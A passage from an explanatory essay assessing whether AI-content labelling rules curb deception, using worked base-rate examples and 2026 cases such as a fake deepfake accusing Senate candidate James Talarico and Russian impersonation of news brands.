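Fuller compliance makes a missing label much better evidence that a person made the item, but slightly worse evidence that the item is honest. This happens because labelling takes honest items out of the unlabelled group and leaves the deceptive ones in it. With *N* items in total, *A* made with AI, *D* of those deceptive and a share *q* of the honest ones labelled, the deceptive share of unlabelled items is

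*D* / (*N* − *q* × (*A* − *D*)).

In this example the share never rises above 2.4 per cent, so labels barely change how risky it is to trust an unlabelled item. But implied authenticity, which experiments have found on a small scale, could make readers think the risk has fallen. *New EU laws make AI content labels compulsory*, from the Australian university UniSC, calls this a "boomerang effect".

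### A false accusation in a Senate race

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who appeared to accuse James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of sexually assaulting him at school. The accusation was false. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026), in *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, quotes the real former student, who said the man in the video was not him and that Talarico had never abused him. The post's text did not mention AI, but a detection tool rated its two clips as more than 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated.

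According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. Independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for videos of fake whistleblowers. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked about it. Even if the video had carried a label, people who read the accusation in a chatbot's answer might never have seen the label.

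The view count may exaggerate how many people were reached. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of fictitious posts about Democratic candidates. Reach is also a poor measure of influence. DiResta (2026) argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether they change public opinion remains uncertain.

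Talarico was also the subject of a deepfake that did carry a label. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* describes an advertisement by the National Republican Senatorial Committee in which an AI-generated Talarico recites the real Talarico's years-old social media posts and adds approving comments, such as "So true." The words "AI generated" appear on the screen, though IBTimes UK's *Republicans Release AI Deepfake of James Talarico* reports that critics found them easy to miss.

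The party committee labelled its deepfake and the anonymous account did not, which supports the critics. But the advertisement also casts doubt on their assumption that a fake stops being useful once the audience knows it is fake. Deepfakes keep some of their influence after a warning, so a campaign may be able to label one and still damage its opponent.

### Borrowed news brands and AI video accounts

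Other operations impersonate real news outlets. Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026) summarises a count by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Between March 2023 and September 2026, NewsGuard found 906 fake reports that Russian operations had published under the names of 163 real outlets in 21 countries. Euronews was the most common target, with 82 reports. The operators copy a broadcaster's logo and graphics, and sometimes clone a reporter's voice, so an AI label would expose the imitation.

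NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports an 850 per cent increase in fakes over the last year. The count includes only the fakes that NewsGuard found, so better searching could account for part of the rise.

People who run accounts mainly to get views have less need to hide their use of AI. AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* examined 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-made content, in 20 languages. Their 43,000 posts had 4.5 billion views, an average of about 105,000 each. Much of the content was sexualised or trivial, but the accounts also spread false news and anti-immigrant stories. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*, the full report, adds that the accounts sometimes made fake medical advice and racist material look like news.

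On these accounts, 55 per cent of the AI content had no label. TikTok itself had labelled less than 1.38 per cent, so creators must have added nearly all the labels. Some creators are therefore willing to disclose their use of AI at least some of the time, but only 10 per cent did so consistently. The totals also do not show whether creators labelled the harmful posts or only the harmless ones.

### Marks that do not depend on the uploader

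Defenders of labelling rules reply that the rules can work without a deceiver's cooperation if AI systems mark everything they make and platforms turn the marks into labels. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that labelling currently often depends on what uploaders declare. A mark added by default could expose people who lie when they upload a file but do nothing to hide where it came from.

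Default marking can work well when the generator and the platform use compatible systems. IPTC notes that in Indicator's March audit, three of the five platforms labelled everything made with OpenAI's models. The Washington Post's earlier test, *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), found that only one of the eight told users the video was not real.

Marks that AI tools add by default can work against deceivers only if the deceivers use those tools. Some do use mainstream AI products. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that the company disrupted in October 2026. They hid behind invented journalists and a think tank, and even a correct "AI-generated" label would not have told readers who was behind the articles.

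Default marks could change what a missing label means even if they caught few deceivers. In the invented feed with 90 per cent honest labelling, if marks led platforms to label 4 of the 20 deceptive items, 16 of the 834 unlabelled items would be deceptive. That is 1.9 per cent, just below the 2 per cent in the whole feed, so a missing label would have become weak evidence of honesty. This happens whenever deceptive items are more likely to carry a label than items as a whole.

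No known study has measured what share of deliberately deceptive items carries a readable mark on reaching platforms. The share may be low, because marks can disappear or be removed, and some tools add none. According to Indicator, better coordination between companies would not solve the problem of deceivers using such tools. In August 2026, Indicator looked for AI detection tools from thirteen companies. It found them for six and fooled all but one.

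Text is especially difficult to label. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Google was watermarking its AI models' text but OpenAI was not, and it found no text watermark from Anthropic. OpenAI had developed a method but worried about tampering and about stigmatising people who write English as a second language. Article 50 has since required text to carry marks, but the requirement does not make them harder to remove.

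Marks that apps add by default are therefore most useful against careless and casual deceivers. A prankster's fake flood picture, posted straight from a popular app, may be labelled automatically, but an experienced state operation has the time and money to avoid the label.

### A missing label as grounds for action

Defenders also argue that a missing label gives platforms and courts grounds to act against a deceiver. X, which has no general labelling requirement, introduced a narrow rule of this kind in March 2026. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* reports that creators who post undisclosed AI videos of armed conflict now lose their share of advertising and other revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again.

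X's rule cuts off payment for sharing unlabelled AI war videos, but it does not stop anyone from sharing them, as 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* (2026) points out. It also cannot deter accounts that X does not pay. About a week after the rule was introduced, AI fakes of captured American soldiers and burning embassies were still circulating, according to LexisNexis' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. A week is too short to judge the policy, though, and nobody has published a count of such videos before and after it.

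Platforms often remove deceptive AI content under rules other than those on labelling. TikTok removed accounts for impersonation after the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback reported a group of AI-generated "doctors" who gave health advice. Two videos from one of the accounts already had more than 14 million views between them. YouTube banned six channels and stopped payments to four others after Indicator investigated AI videos about fake court verdicts and lawyers.

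In both cases the platform had grounds to act without a labelling duty, but it acted only after outsiders had found the accounts. A new duty would not solve the problem of finding them. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, finds that enforcing disclosure rules depends largely on being able to tell AI-generated content from the rest.

If a platform can detect AI content, a missing label becomes a better sign of deception as more honest makers label their items. In the invented feed, only 10 per cent of unlabelled AI items are deceptive when nobody uses labels. If honest makers label 90 per cent of their AI items, that share rises to 53 per cent (20 of 38), which gives moderators good reason to examine unlabelled AI items closely. If honest makers label only 30 per cent, the share is 14 per cent, and moderators would mostly find people who had forgotten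 or not bothered to label. This argument for labelling rules is therefore sound in principle but weak while so many harmless AI items go unlabelled.

China's public authorities are the only ones known to have acted against missing labels on a large scale. Article 50 does not cover private individuals who post fakes in their own time.

### Deception without AI

An AI label does not help when a deceiver uses other methods. Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* describes posts from September 2026 in which text added to authentic footage of celebrities, including Sarah Jessica Parker and Julia Roberts, falsely claimed that they supported a campaign against the Democrats. Adding text to a video does not require AI. Other posts in the same operation imitated the BBC, CNN and Politico.

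Bloomberg's report, as quoted by Political Wire, describes AI-fabricated clips of Roberts and other stars promoting the same campaign. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) describes 16 celebrity videos with the CNN logo. The two reports may cover different clips or differ on how some were made. Either way, an AI-labelling rule would require a label on a fabricated clip of Roberts but not on a real one with a false caption, although both mislead viewers about what she supports.

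Russian operations were deceiving readers well before these tools existed. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that one operation used a false persona in 2016 to place articles on independent news sites, and another in 2020 recruited real freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for.

No reliable figure has been found for the share of misleading news that involves AI, but the invented feed illustrates why that share matters. Suppose that 40 of the 800 items made without AI are deceptive, as well as the 20 AI fakes, so that the feed contains 60 deceptive items, or 6 per cent. Even if every AI item carried a label, including the fakes, the other 40 deceptive items would be unlabelled. They make up two thirds of the deceptive items and 5 per cent of the unlabelled ones.

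Harm labels could cover both kinds, but somebody has to check each item first. In September 2026, Indicator reported that crowdsourced fact-checking on Instagram had covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

### Proving where authentic material came from

Another approach is to help honest publishers prove the origin of their material by signing it with Content Credentials. A deceiver who copies Euronews's logo still cannot sign a file as Euronews without its signing key. The Center for Data Innovation (2024) proposed encouraging voluntary labels of this kind on all online content instead of requiring them on AI content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has said that as AI improves it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Daily AI News' *Really, you made this without AI?*.

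This approach becomes useful only when most authentic material has verified credentials. Suppose that 5 per cent of the 800 human-made items in the original invented feed have them, that nobody labels AI content, and that the 20 AI fakes are the only deceptive items. The fakes are then 2.1 per cent of the 960 items without credentials, so a reader can infer almost nothing from the lack of them. If 90 per cent of the human-made items have credentials, the fakes are 7.1 per cent of the rest. If honest makers also label 90 per cent of their AI items, only 118 items have neither a label nor credentials, and 17 per cent of those are deceptive.

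Readers would then have some reason to be careful with an item that has neither. But the other 83 per cent would be honest, and might include a witness's video of a police shooting, filmed on an old phone that cannot sign files. If platforms demoted everything without proof, fewer people would see some of the most important footage.

Credentials are still far less common than that. Fast Company Middle East calls them a "nutrition label" that keeps getting lost, although the technology has existed for years and Adobe, Google and Nvidia support it. No known field study has tested whether credentials make people less likely to believe a fake news report.

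Even perfect credentials on the original footage of Parker and Roberts would not have stopped anyone from adding false text to it. A careful viewer could compare the altered clip with the signed original, and a broadcaster could show journalists that a clip with its logo lacked its signature. But someone scrolling through a feed would first have to notice that the signature was missing, which is probably harder than noticing a label.
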